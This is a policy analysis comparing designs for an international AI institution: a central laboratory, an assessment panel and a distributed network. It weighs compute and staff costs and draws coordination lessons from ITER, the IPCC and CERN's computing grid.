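"CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that builds frontier models, one that studies how to make AI safe, or one that builds AI tools for other sciences. A typical project at the first kind of laboratory needs thousands of times more computing power than one at either of the others.

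By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Safety researchers often use small models, such as those with 8 billion weights. Training one from scratch on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion operations, or about 5 × 10²². Adjusting an already trained model of the same size with a billion tokens takes a thousandth of that.

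Training a scientific tool can also take little computing power. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips over a few weeks. If 200 chips each performed 10¹⁴ operations a second for three weeks, the training took about 4 × 10²² operations.

The table shows how long each job would take on 1,000 modern chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second. Its frontier-scale example uses 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

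| Job | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a small model for a safety experiment | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Under a minute |
| Train the small model from scratch | 5 × 10²² | 13 hours |
| Train a scientific tool like AlphaFold 2 | Up to about 4 × 10²² | Up to 10 hours |
| Train a frontier-scale model | 10²⁷ | 32 years |

The proposed laboratory's 400,000 chips could finish the frontier-scale job in 29 days if they all worked as one machine. A single site with 80,000 chips would need nearly five months. The job would cost about €380 million, including wear on the equipment, electricity and maintenance. That covers only one successful run. Developers also pay for failed runs, smaller experiments that settle the design, and further training that teaches a model to complete tasks.

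#### A laboratory for safety research

A safety laboratory with 10,000 chips and 500 staff would need roughly €1.1 billion over three years, or €370 million a year. At the prices in the 2024 plan, the chips, links and buildings would cost about €0.6 billion. Staff would add €0.45 billion if the average employee cost €300,000 a year, and electricity and other costs would make up the rest. The annual figure is about a quarter of CERN's budget and more than five times what Britain planned to spend on its AI Security Institute in 2026/27.

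Those 10,000 chips would take more than three years to train one frontier-scale model, so the laboratory would have to study models built by others. Like Britain's testers, it would need the companies' consent to study the newest closed models. A government that wanted its researchers to be independent of the companies would have to pay for a laboratory that could train frontier models.

Some safety research also needs far more computing power than the small experiments in the table. Juijn and colleagues expect that further progress in interpretability, the search for the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour, will require large computers. They would also fund work on AI with mathematical guarantees about its behaviour, systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, and systems that copy the way people reason.

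#### A laboratory for science

Scientific data can cost more than chips. AlphaFold 2 was trained on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring and publishing. CERN recorded 252 petabytes of raw data from the collider's experiments in 2025. It processes this data on a worldwide grid of computing centres and takes part in an EU project, ODISSEE, to manage even larger amounts with AI. A new laboratory for scientific AI would get little from 400,000 chips if the fields it served had no such data. It might achieve more by spending its money on measurements, or on engineers who help biologists and physicists put their records into a usable form.

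The 2024 plan mixes the missions, because its laboratory would put trustworthy AI first and spread its computers over 3 to 10 research programmes, but could also train large commercial models. If the programmes shared 200,000 superchips equally, each would get between 20,000 and about 67,000, fewer than the 100,000 that OpenAI and xAI each expected to have at one site in 2025. The directors could lend most of the machines to one programme for a few months, but the others would have to wait, and the laboratory would lose some of the variety meant to set it apart from the companies.

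### A laboratory without competitors

Another group of proposals would remove the race. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of MAGIC's work, but companies could still make AI for narrow purposes.

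A laboratory in this position wouldn't have to match companies' purchases of new chips or release a model before its researchers understood it. The money would instead go to enforcement, because governments would need to know who owned large computers and what those computers were running. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address how governments might agree on a ban or enforce it, and they gave no budget. The United States and China hold most of the computing power in large AI clusters, so both would have to join the ban for MAGIC to avoid competing with other developers.

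Haydn Belfield, a University of Cambridge researcher who commented on the think tank's 2025 blueprint, addressed enforcement in a 2025 paper that paired a joint laboratory with an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would check that each country regulated frontier AI properly, and a separate agreement would bar countries that failed the check from importing advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together in a single large project.

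Governments want the chips, so Belfield's scheme gives them a practical reason to accept inspectors. But it depends on a few countries keeping control of the chip supply, and a country that learned to make its own chips could ignore the agency. China would have good reason to see an American-led laboratory as a rival. Belfield thinks these institutions could take years or decades to build, whereas the 2024 plan called for a competitive laboratory within two years.

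The cost of an exclusive laboratory is hard to estimate. It might need far fewer chips than AI companies own today, because nobody would be trying to overtake it. But if members also expected it to provide advanced AI to all their citizens and businesses, it would need at least a large share of the computers that companies now use to serve customers.

### Hiring 3,000 people

CERN spends about CHF 220,000 a year on each full-time member of staff, including allowances and other employment costs. Juijn and colleagues budgeted €500,000 per person, a little over twice as much. According to a presentation on its five-yearly pay review, CERN compares its salaries with those in its main recruitment market. An AI laboratory that did the same would compare its salaries with those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2024, frontier AI companies had offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares.

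The laboratory could afford to pay more. Staff make up only 14% of its three-year cost, compared with 41% of CERN's spending. Doubling average pay to €1 million would add €4.5 billion, about as much as a 24% rise in chip prices. The difficulty would be political, since finance ministers would have to defend salaries several times their own. Even then, the few dozen people whom every company wants might turn down €1 million.

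CERN attracts physicists in a way that no AI laboratory could copy, because anyone who wants to work with the highest-energy collisions has to use its collider, even if another employer pays better. Juijn and colleagues write that CERN employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists, which is plausible only if they count the thousands of visiting users. AI researchers, by contrast, can already find the largest computers at companies.

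A central laboratory could plausibly attract researchers whose alternative is a university. Many academics left for companies because universities couldn't give them enough chips, which a public laboratory could provide. It could also offer freedom to publish, at least in its less secret section. Well-known scientists also help attract other staff. Juijn and colleagues believe that Britain's and America's safety institutes drew technical staff by first hiring prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

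Hiring staff quickly may be harder than paying them. More than 21,000 people applied for staff jobs at CERN in 2025, and it hired 218 of them. To fill 3,000 posts in three years, the AI laboratory would have to hire 1,000 people a year, more than four times as many as CERN, without existing staff to judge the candidates. Europe has people to recruit, including the 13% of its AI graduate students who leave for the United States, but the laboratory would also take researchers from European universities and start-ups that need them.

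### Do AI agents reduce the need for staff?

AI agents now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the leading AI companies, so a laboratory designed today might need fewer than 3,000 people. It would probably need more computing power per person.

AI agents can write a training program in minutes, but running it still takes computing time. A ten-day project might need six days for researchers to write and check the code and four for the computer to run the experiment. If agents cut the first part to one day, the project takes five days. The same team can then finish twice as many projects in the same period, using twice as much computing power.

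The agents use computing power as well. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier for safety tests, an agent that uses 100 million tokens costs $1,000. If each of the 3,000 staff used that much on 220 working days a year, the laboratory would spend $660 million (about €570 million), or 38% of its planned wage bill. This would be worthwhile if agents made researchers about 40% more productive, which is plausible for routine programming but much less certain for choosing what to study.

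A laboratory might respond by hiring fewer programmers and more senior scientists who can spot a bad experiment. Its payroll would shrink by less than its headcount, since companies pay senior people the most. The laboratory would also come to depend on the companies it is supposed to rival or examine, because they own the best agents and could raise prices or cut off access. It could instead run open-weight models on its own chips, but those agents would be somewhat weaker and would leave fewer chips for research.

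### Can public money keep up?

The figures above support the objection that a public frontier laboratory could not keep up with private companies. Governments would argue for years over €31.5 billion, and Alphabet alone planned to spend about five times that in a single year. By the time the laboratory opened, it would have too little computing power to train a competitive model, and taxpayers would own an expensive but second-rate developer.

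Juijn and colleagues reply that Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies by using the same methods. Companies copy one another because investors dislike risk, so a public laboratory could try neglected approaches to trustworthy AI and, if one worked, have something the companies lacked. This is a good argument for public research but a weaker one for buying 200,000 superchips at the start, because most new ideas fail in small experiments. A laboratory could begin with 10,000 chips and buy more when a method's results justified the purchase.

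They answer that people might not come to a laboratory with small computers. They also believe that a few companies will take most of the market for AI, so a cheap public effort would produce models nobody uses. They illustrate this with a graph in which the laboratory pays for itself only above a certain size, but the numbers are invented, so the graph is not evidence for their view. The argument about the market also matters less for a safety laboratory, whose discoveries could be valuable even if nobody bought its models.

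By January 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues had a newer example in the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had built a successful model with relatively modest resources, partly by training it through trial and error on tasks and relying less on human text. They concluded that the richest developer would not automatically win. DeepSeek shows that a smaller organisation can get close to the frontier, and falling computing costs help anyone who follows a few months behind. But DeepSeek's team was already experienced, and larger companies can use the same efficient methods on larger computers.

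Juijn and colleagues say that if the research failed, the laboratory could protect the investment by renting its computers to universities and companies. This protection would be worth most in the early years, before the chips fell too far behind newer ones. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer, but they account for only €6.5 billion of the €24.5 billion cost of construction and equipment.

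## Where do the costs of coordination arise in each design?

Panels spend most of their coordination effort agreeing on a text and when to publish it. Networks of testing institutes spend theirs making their results comparable and settling who may see them. In a laboratory, the most expensive arguments are about where the money goes. ITER, the fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France, was originally due to start operating in 2018, but research is now planned to start in 2035. The delay is partly due to how the partners divided the work.

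### Why coordination grows faster than membership

The UN's AI panel has 40 members, who form 780 pairs (40 × 39, halved so that no pair is counted twice). Doubling the membership to 80 would produce 3,160 pairs, about four times as many.

Working groups reduce the number of pairs of members who need to talk to each other. Suppose the 40 members split into five groups of six and two groups of five. A group of six has 15 pairs and a group of five has 10, so the seven groups have 95 pairs in total. If only the convenors talk across groups, they add 21 pairs, for a total of 116.

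This is only an illustration, since nobody on a panel needs equal contact with everyone else, and the UN panel also met as a whole every week. But dividing a panel into groups makes it harder to share results and keep the draft consistent. If a member of the economics group needs a result from the security group, the request has to pass through two convenors, and either may fail to see why it matters. One group might treat a test score as evidence that AI can replace programmers while another calls the same test unreliable, so somebody has to read the whole draft to catch the contradiction.

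### What happened when universities shared projects

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. They looked at what each team did to coordinate, such as dividing up tasks and passing knowledge between investigators, and what it achieved, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Teams that coordinated more achieved more, but projects with more universities coordinated less and achieved less.

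A mediation analysis, which tested whether the first finding accounted for the second, showed that too little coordination explained why projects with more universities had weaker results. This suggests that a spread-out project can do well if somebody pays for the extra coordination, but teams spread across more universities tend to coordinate less even though they need to coordinate more.

The two researchers had found a similar pattern in 62 projects funded in 1998 and 1999, according to the abstracts in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from an American research centre. Projects that mixed several disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with few, so the difficulty came from working across universities rather than across fields. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped slightly. A 2008 follow-up found that experience of working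 together lowered the barriers to collaboration.

Neither study assigned teams to universities at random, and a failing project may stop holding meetings, so poor coordination could be a result of failure as well as a cause. Another study, *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams* (2007), linked email to fewer coordination problems but found no significant benefit from phone calls or face-to-face meetings. Teams in trouble may meet more often, which would hide any benefit.

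In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. They found that remote teams were less likely than teams in one place to produce work that broke with earlier ideas, and more likely to develop established ones. They argue that people can divide up technical work at a distance once an idea is clear, but find it harder to combine half-formed ideas. A panel that reviews published results should therefore lose less from distance than a laboratory trying to invent a method.

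However, *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration*, by Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, cites earlier research showing that papers with more authors get more citations. That supports large teams, but not necessarily teams spread across different places, since co-authors may all work in the same building. A larger team also has more members who will cite the paper in their own later work.

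### Panels: choosing members and agreeing on words

Selecting the UN panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants probably took little staff time. If two officials each spent 15 minutes on every application, they would have needed about 1,300 hours, or about nine months of one person's time. Balancing region, gender and discipline is harder, because dropping one candidate can upset all three and officials can't just take the next name on a ranked list. Members serve three-year terms, so the UN will have to repeat the selection.

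Agreeing on a text takes more effort, and the effort rises steeply with the number of people who can block it. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of objecting to a particular sentence. The chance that at least one objects is 55% with 40 participants and 91% with 120, roughly the number of governments at a typical meeting of the climate panel (IPCC). These figures are too high for some sentences, because real governments form blocs and do not object independently. They still help to explain why the AI panel lets members record an objection but not stop publication, and why the IPCC needs about five days to approve one summary.

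### The IPCC's argument over dates

Governments can disagree about a report's schedule as well as its text. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. In January 2024 governments decided that the final synthesis would be ready by late 2029 and asked for a schedule, by month and year, for the other volumes, which they first discussed in Sofia that summer, according to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7* (2026). In October 2026 they were still discussing options. Settling the previous assessment's timetable took one year and 11 months, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*.

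Some countries want all three main volumes in 2028, in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement that ends late that year. Under the plan the IPCC proposed in Lima in October 2025, governments would have approved the volumes in May, June and July 2028. Other countries want more time. Carbon Brief reported from Lima that they worry that reviewing three reports back to back would overwhelm governments that have few staff, and that researchers need time to fill gaps in the literature. Saudi Arabia and India asked for publication in 2029, according to AFP's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (The Star, 2026).

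Both sides have a serious case, because a report that misses the stocktake will have less influence on the next round of national climate pledges, while one that only rich countries have had time to read will have less authority in other countries. The argument is partly about who the report is for, so a better secretariat could not have settled it.

Disagreement within the IPCC has still disrupted its work and taken up delegates' time. In Lima, the chair proposed adopting only the 2026 budget as a last resort, which left authors and officials without a full workplan, according to Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute. About 330 delegates from more than 100 countries then met in Bangkok in March 2026 and failed to agree for the fifth meeting in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). If each spent four days there, the meeting took up about 1,320 working days, or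 six years of one person's work. Delegates had other business too, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, found that the friction had spread to unrelated items, including the IPCC's procedures and the secretariat's progress reports.

The UN's AI panel has avoided this dispute because governments fixed its main deadline in the resolution that created it, by tying the annual report to a yearly meeting.

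### Rivalry inside the United Nations

The AI panel has another coordination problem, because it depends on agencies that compete with one another. Several UN bodies have overlapping responsibilities for AI and seek money from the same shrinking pool of donors. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that as a result the agencies fight over mandates, lobby governments for positions that would strengthen them at another agency's expense, and interpret rules to suit themselves.

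Governments responded by trying to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support for the panel. That protects the members' independence but doesn't remove the rivalry between UN offices, because the panel's support staff came from seven parts of the UN. A note-taker on loan from a UN agency may have one manager who wants the panel's draft finished and another who wants the agency's own AI programme to look important. This account comes from Oweke, who took part in the negotiations and had a stake in them, but it is plausible that offices that need the same donors have an incentive to compete.

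### Networks: methods, languages and secrets

The ten members of the international network of testing institutes form 45 pairs. With a common guide to testing, they don't have to negotiate methods pair by pair, but all ten have to accept the guide, and somebody has to revise it as models change.

Translation also adds work. The institutes would need 4,500 translations to put 500 test questions into nine other languages. At ten minutes each, including a check by a second speaker, that is 750 hours. Any later improvement to a question would have to be made in all ten languages, so it would take ten times as much work in a joint test as in a test in one language.

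Confidential data is probably the harder obstacle. An institute that has promised a developer secrecy can't share the model's answers with a foreign partner without permission. If all ten members wanted access to unreleased models from five developers, they would need 50 agreements, unless the companies accepted a standard contract. The institutes also need to keep their own test questions private, because a test loses much of its value once its questions leak into training data. These problems partly explain the appeal of testing open-weight models together.

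A network also needs its members to deliver what they promise. The EU's cybersecurity competence centre works with a network of national centres. By the end of 2024, member states had not yet made their voluntary contributions to its joint projects or its administration, according to the European Court of Auditors. The centre published no total for what its members had contributed before it took charge of its own finances. Voluntary contributions are easy to agree to at the founding, but staff then have to chase members for years to collect them.

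The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park are a network with no permanent office, so each new host has to rebuild working relationships that the previous host had already established. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summits still depend on an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda that each host sets. It recommends a more durable secretariat and more coordination between hosts.

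### ITER: one machine from seven partners

ITER's partners (China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) had to bargain before they could build anything. France and Japan both wanted the reactor, and the partners took about a year and a half to choose between them. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for a fifth of the staff posts, a share of Europe's contracts and several joint research projects in Japan.

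The partners then divided the machine among themselves. They supply about 90% of it as finished components rather than money, according to slides from a fusion school at ICTP (2026), a physics institute in Trieste. The EU's share is five-elevenths, and each of the other six partners has one-eleventh. Each partner has its own agency, which signs contracts with manufacturers, usually domestic ones.

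Governments like this arrangement because money for a foreign project is spent at home. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) reports that the agency has awarded more than $1.5 billion to companies, universities and laboratories in the United States. Each partner's engineers also learn to make parts that a future fusion industry might need.

But the central organisation has to assemble parts from manufacturers it did not hire. The vacuum vessel, a ring-shaped steel chamber that will hold the burning fuel, has nine sectors that must fit together precisely. South Korea made four of them, according to ITER (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe made the other five and had delivered the last by early October 2026. In 2022 ITER's managers disclosed that the edges of the first sectors did not match the design closely enough for the planned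 welding, and the repairs helped force a new schedule. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistake, but with two manufacturers and two agencies, more people have to agree on what went wrong, who should repair it and who pays.

The arrangement also duplicates staff. ITER's central organisation had 1,091 employees in March 2026. Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, had more than 420 at the end of 2024, and six other agencies do similar work. Many of these people would be needed anyway to buy the parts, but a single purchasing office would need fewer.

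### How the cost and schedule changed

| Plan | Start of operation | Start with full fusion fuel | EU cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 | €2.7 billion |
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | €6.6 billion for construction, in 2008 prices |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | €12 billion for construction, in 2008 prices |
| 2024 | 2035 | 2039 | €25.8 billion for everything the EU must deliver, in 2024 prices |

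The early dates come from *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* (World Nuclear News), and the first cost estimate comes from *Commission puts ITER funding in spotlight* (EUbusiness, 2010). The Energy Bulletin published a report on the 2016 schedule, and *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* (The Fusion Report, 2026) gives the 2039 date.

The cost estimates cover different things, so dividing the last by the first would exaggerate the growth, but two comparisons are fair. The EU's construction cost rose by €5.4 billion, or 82%, between the 2010 and 2016 plans, according to Agence Europe. Its total bill then rose from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion under the 2024 plan, or 19%, in constant prices. The plans' dates aren't directly comparable either, because the earlier plans began with a brief test of a partly finished machine, whereas under the 2024 plan operation starts only when a more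 complete one can do research.

The European Court of Auditors has warned about ITER for more than a decade. In 2014 it found that the project was at least 30 months late and that its schedule was unrealistic, according to Research Professional News (2014). ITER also had no contractual system to limit and penalise contractors' cost overruns, although EU ministers had called for one in 2010.

In 2025 the auditors accepted that the project had needed a new plan but found that the 2024 plan exposed the EU to more risk. ITER's governing council uses that plan to manage the work but has never formally approved it. The treaty behind ITER expires in 2042, and the council can extend it by ten years, to 2052, but the plan runs until 2059. Seven governments would therefore have to agree on a further extension, or the partners would have to stop seven years early. A French decree also requires the reactor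 to be operating by April 2037, which leaves about two years for further delay.

Coordination did not cause all of this. Nobody has built such a reactor before, and the auditors list technical changes, such as replacing beryllium with tungsten on the wall that faces the fuel. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also raised prices. But under ITER's rules, a technical problem easily leads to a negotiation among the partners. The tungsten wall requires 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with radio waves, so the partners had to reconsider whose factories would get the work. Fusion for Energy offered to supply up to 16 gyrotrons, partly to strengthen European industry, if it could pay less cash in return.

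### When a partner's government changes its mind

ITER also depends on political decisions made by seven members. In 2017 the United States cut its contribution for the year from a planned $105 million to $50 million, according to a Reuters report carried by the Energy Bulletin. *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (2017) describes how ITER's director-general went to Washington to warn officials that the cuts could delay the reactor. American funding later recovered, with Congress providing $240 million for 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. Russia has remained a partner despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Brussels faces a dilemma over relying on Russian technology.

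Another cash shortage appeared in 2026. According to ITER (2025), the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in November 2025, measured against a plan that had only recently moved the deadline by a decade. In June 2026 the council publicly praised ITER's progress and did not mention any shortfall. But according to a letter from three staff unions, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), the council told managers at its June meeting to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of annual income, because several members were expected to pay less cash between 2026 and 2028.

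ITER's managers planned to cut 6–8% of posts, or about 65 to 87 jobs, and to postpone work on around 20 systems. The unions object that ITER can resume the work once it has the money but might not get the dismissed specialists back. The unions are a party to the dispute, and ITER has not published its own account of the shortfall. But their letter gives detailed dates and sums and quotes the staff rules, and they are unlikely to have invented these.

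The episode points to an advantage of in-kind contributions, which are usually criticized as hard to coordinate. Components are harder to manage than cash, but they are also harder to withhold, because a government that cancels one hurts its own manufacturers.

### Why did CERN coordinate more cheaply?

A single organisation, CERN, was in charge of building most of the Large Hadron Collider. Member states paid mainly in cash, and CERN's engineers chose the design and signed the contracts. If one part cost more than expected, the director-general could move money from another. At ITER, one partner agency's savings are not automatically available to another agency that has run out of money.

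Governments still wanted their firms to benefit. CERN generally buys from the cheapest qualified bidder in its member states, but it sometimes lets a firm win by matching the lowest price if the firm's country has received little work. This spreads contracts at little extra cost because CERN decides what it needs before anyone discusses nationality. ITER's partners divided most of the work among themselves before anyone knew what the parts would cost.

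CERN also had the advantage of an existing site, a tunnel and 40 years of experience in building accelerators, while ITER had to set up an organisation and obtain a nuclear licence. CERN had planned to start the collider in 2005, but the first collisions came in November 2009, about four years late. The difference in difficulty probably accounts for a good part of the gap between that delay and ITER's 17 years.

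The collider's detectors are also evidence that in-kind contributions can work. Universities and institutes in many countries built large parts of the detectors and brought them to Geneva. The builders were scientists who needed the finished detector for their own research, so they had a strong reason to make their parts fit, whereas an ITER manufacturer can be paid in full without ever using the reactor.

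### What would an AI laboratory have to bargain over?

A central AI laboratory could not divide its largest contract among its members. In the €31.5 billion European plan, €13 billion goes on chips that only a few foreign companies can supply. Members would have to compete for the rest, especially the €6.5 billion for buildings and power equipment and the 3,000 jobs.

The easiest compromise would be to give several countries a computing site each. But if the chips were split among five sites, a frontier-scale training run at one site would take about five times as long as on all the chips together. ITER's partners make their components separately, but they can bring them together at the end.

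Delays caused by disagreements between governments would also cost a central AI laboratory more than they would at CERN or ITER, because chips lose their usefulness faster than a steel vessel does. In the European plan, chips and the links between them would cost about €18.6 billion. If they last five years, each idle year wastes about €3.7 billion. A sensible laboratory would settle its site and power supply before ordering chips.

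CERN needs little security clearance because it publishes its results. An AI laboratory with dangerous models would have to check the people who handle them, and its member states would have to trust one another's checks. Twenty-five states form 300 pairs that might disagree about whom to trust, so a common standard would be worth a long negotiation. Even with a common standard, the laboratory would lose 750 person-years of restricted work if 3,000 recruits each had to wait three months for clearance.

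Elections in member countries can also disrupt a laboratory's funding. If each of 25 members holds one every four years, there will be more than 60 during a ten-year project. Contributions fixed by treaty give some protection, since a new government has to break an obligation to stop paying, rather than just leave a line out of its budget. ITER's shortfall suggests that some governments will do it anyway, so a laboratory would be wise to keep several months' spending in reserve.

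### Which costs come back every year?

| Design | Mainly at the founding | Every year or every cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment panel | Mandate, rules and choice of host office | Choosing members, drafting, review, approval and fundraising |
| Network of testing institutes | Membership, a common method and rules on secrecy | Updating tests, translating them, comparing results and arranging access to new models |
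| Central laboratory | Site, legal form, each state's share and rules for contracts | Collecting contributions, vetting new staff and agreeing on changes to the plan |

A panel is quick to set up, and most of its coordination costs recur with each report. These costs make up much of its total cost because a panel has no expensive equipment. Travel alone accounts for 45% of the IPCC's budget. Cutting one approval session or one layer of review therefore saves money in every report cycle.

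A laboratory's members will probably have their worst arguments at the beginning, when they choose the site and decide who pays. After that, a laboratory with pooled cash and one purchasing office can settle most questions internally. ITER's partners reached their founding agreement more easily by promising work to everyone, but they have had to renegotiate parts of it whenever the design, the price or a government changed. Arguing longer at the start over cash shares and a single purchasing office would probably have cost them less.

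## Which design suits research that is spread over many places?

A distributed institute suits most AI research, because researchers can use a computer in another country and many of their experiments are small. The main exception is training a frontier model, which works best at one large site or at a few sites with very fast links. An assessment panel can draw on published work from anywhere, but it has little access to what AI companies keep private, and its evidence quickly goes out of date.

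### Where are the people, the models and the computers?

AI research can be distributed in three senses: where its researchers work, where its papers and models come from, and where its computers are.

Researchers are the hardest to count. The United Nations panel lists engineering talent among the resources held by a few firms in a few countries, but it gives no number of researchers for each country. Its own recruitment suggests that expertise is more widely spread, since the 2,600 applicants for its 40 seats came from more than 140 countries. Both can be true, because many countries have people who can study, test and adapt models, but few have a team that has trained a frontier model.

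The panel does give figures for models and computers.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Companies produced 91% of these notable models. American and Chinese companies also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

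Open-weight models come from many countries. Besides American and Chinese models, the United Nations panel names Mistral in Europe, Falcon in the United Arab Emirates, GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. BigScience, a consortium with volunteers in dozens of countries, trained an early open-weight model, BLOOM (2022), on a single public supercomputer in France. But most published research on AI's effects covers rich countries and English-speaking settings.

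According to the table, China produced about three times as many notable models per unit of computing power as the United States. The true gap may be smaller, since developers can rent machines abroad and the list of clusters includes only known ones. Still, a country seems able to contribute a good deal to AI research without a matching share of the world's chips.

The computing figures are also old. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), whose data end in March 2025. The paper found that companies' share of total computing power had grown quickly while that of governments and universities had shrunk. It also found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, so machines built since March 2025 could have changed the shares.

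No single data centre holds much of the world's AI computing power. In December 2025 the total was equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. A public institute would therefore find AI computers in many places, though most are in two countries and controlled by companies.

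### Is a computer like a collider?

CERN's members had to choose one place for its collider because it works only as a whole. Computing power can be split between places, since two half-size clusters can each do half the work. A researcher in Lisbon can also send a program to a supercomputer in Finland and read the results the next morning.

Most AI experiments also fit into a small part of a cluster. At the rates used earlier, 1,000 chips can train a model with 8 billion weights from scratch in about 13 hours. A site with 10,000 chips could complete about 18 such runs a day, each for a different team, and none of the teams would need to be nearby.

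The collider comparison fits a frontier training run better, because the run needs a huge number of chips working at once and constantly exchanging results. Whether AI needs a "CERN" therefore depends largely on whether governments want to train frontier models or do other research.

### How CERN shares its computing

CERN has one collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), but does most of its computing elsewhere. According to *WLCG evolution towards the High-Luminosity LHC* (Litmaath, 2026), the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid linked more than 140 sites in over 40 countries in June 2026. The grid has about 1.4 million processor cores, according to CERN, which supplies only about a fifth of the grid's resources.

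CERN records the collider's data on tape and sends copies to large national or regional centres (CORDIS, *Worldwide computing grid set to handle data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider*). There were 15 of these centres in 2024 (WLCG, 2024), and they store the data long term. More than 140 smaller centres run simulations and help physicists analyse the results.

Funding agencies promise resources in 66 written agreements, according to the WLCG strategy. Each country can divide its promise among its institutions. CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre, puts Spain's share at about 5% of the resources at the large and smaller centres. For ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, Valencia provides 60% of what Spain's smaller centres contribute, Barcelona 25% and Madrid 15%. The Nordic countries share one large centre with machines in several of them, according to NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier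 1 facility Annual report 2025*.

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid is good evidence that countries can pool computers for decades without a large central organisation. Campana, Britton and Boccali describe its "thin management layer" and rules of trust that work across borders in *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid input to the ESPP24-26*. Governments can spend their contributions at home, as with the ITER fusion reactor, but the contributions don't have to fit together like ITER's steel sectors. If Valencia's new processors arrive late, another centre can run the waiting jobs.

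The grid is weaker evidence about training AI models. Physicists can analyse each collision separately, so they can split the work into millions of independent tasks. The grid runs over 2 million tasks a day. If all its cores were busy, the average task would occupy one core for about 17 hours, which makes it easy to send to a single site. In AI training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the chips training one model can't run separately for a day without some loss.

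The grid's users also want the same data from the same machine, and they plan to publish their findings. But an AI institute's members might disagree about what to study, and they could hardly put copies of a dangerous model at 140 sites.

### The case for a distributed institute

The best-known proposal for an AI institute spread across a continent is the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, or EDIRAS. The European Commission's seven-member Group of Chief Scientific Advisors proposed it in *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). EDIRAS would offer researchers at public universities and non-profit institutes computing power, cloud services, carefully prepared datasets, access to specialists, and training. A separate council would give them grants.

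The advisers wanted to help researchers in every field, especially fields that so far use little AI, rather than pursue a single flagship goal. A historian who wants to read damaged manuscripts may need a few chips, clean images and a programmer's help for a month. Moving to a central laboratory would only take the historian farther from the archive. The advisers also found that many scholars, including leading AI experts, hardly knew how to use the tools and computers already available. Local help might therefore be more useful to them than extra chips.

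A Commission official suggested ELIXIR as a model, according to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024). ELIXIR connects biological databases and services that institutes run in different European countries. A biologist can use data from another country without moving there, and the people who know a database best can keep running it. This design would suit the part of EDIRAS that provides data and training, but it is less helpful for large computers, because searching a distant database is much easier than training one AI model in several places.

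Kimmo Koski, who headed Finland's national computing centre and coordinated the group that runs the European supercomputer LUMI, also preferred a distributed institute. He told Science|Business that expanding existing facilities would be cheaper, more practical and better in quality than starting again, and that most of CERN's scientists are based around the world. CERN's figures support his last point, with nearly five users for every member of staff in 2025.

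Three of the advisers, including their chair, Nicole Grobert, also warned in Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science* (2024) that a central institute could draw the best people away from universities and companies, and that governments would then need other policies to undo the damage. They cited the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, where a review found the centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole research community.

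The concern about universities is reasonable, particularly for countries that already lose researchers abroad. The British example is less convincing, because the reviewers criticised who sat on the institute's board, and a board can be unrepresentative whether the institute is in one city or spread over several.

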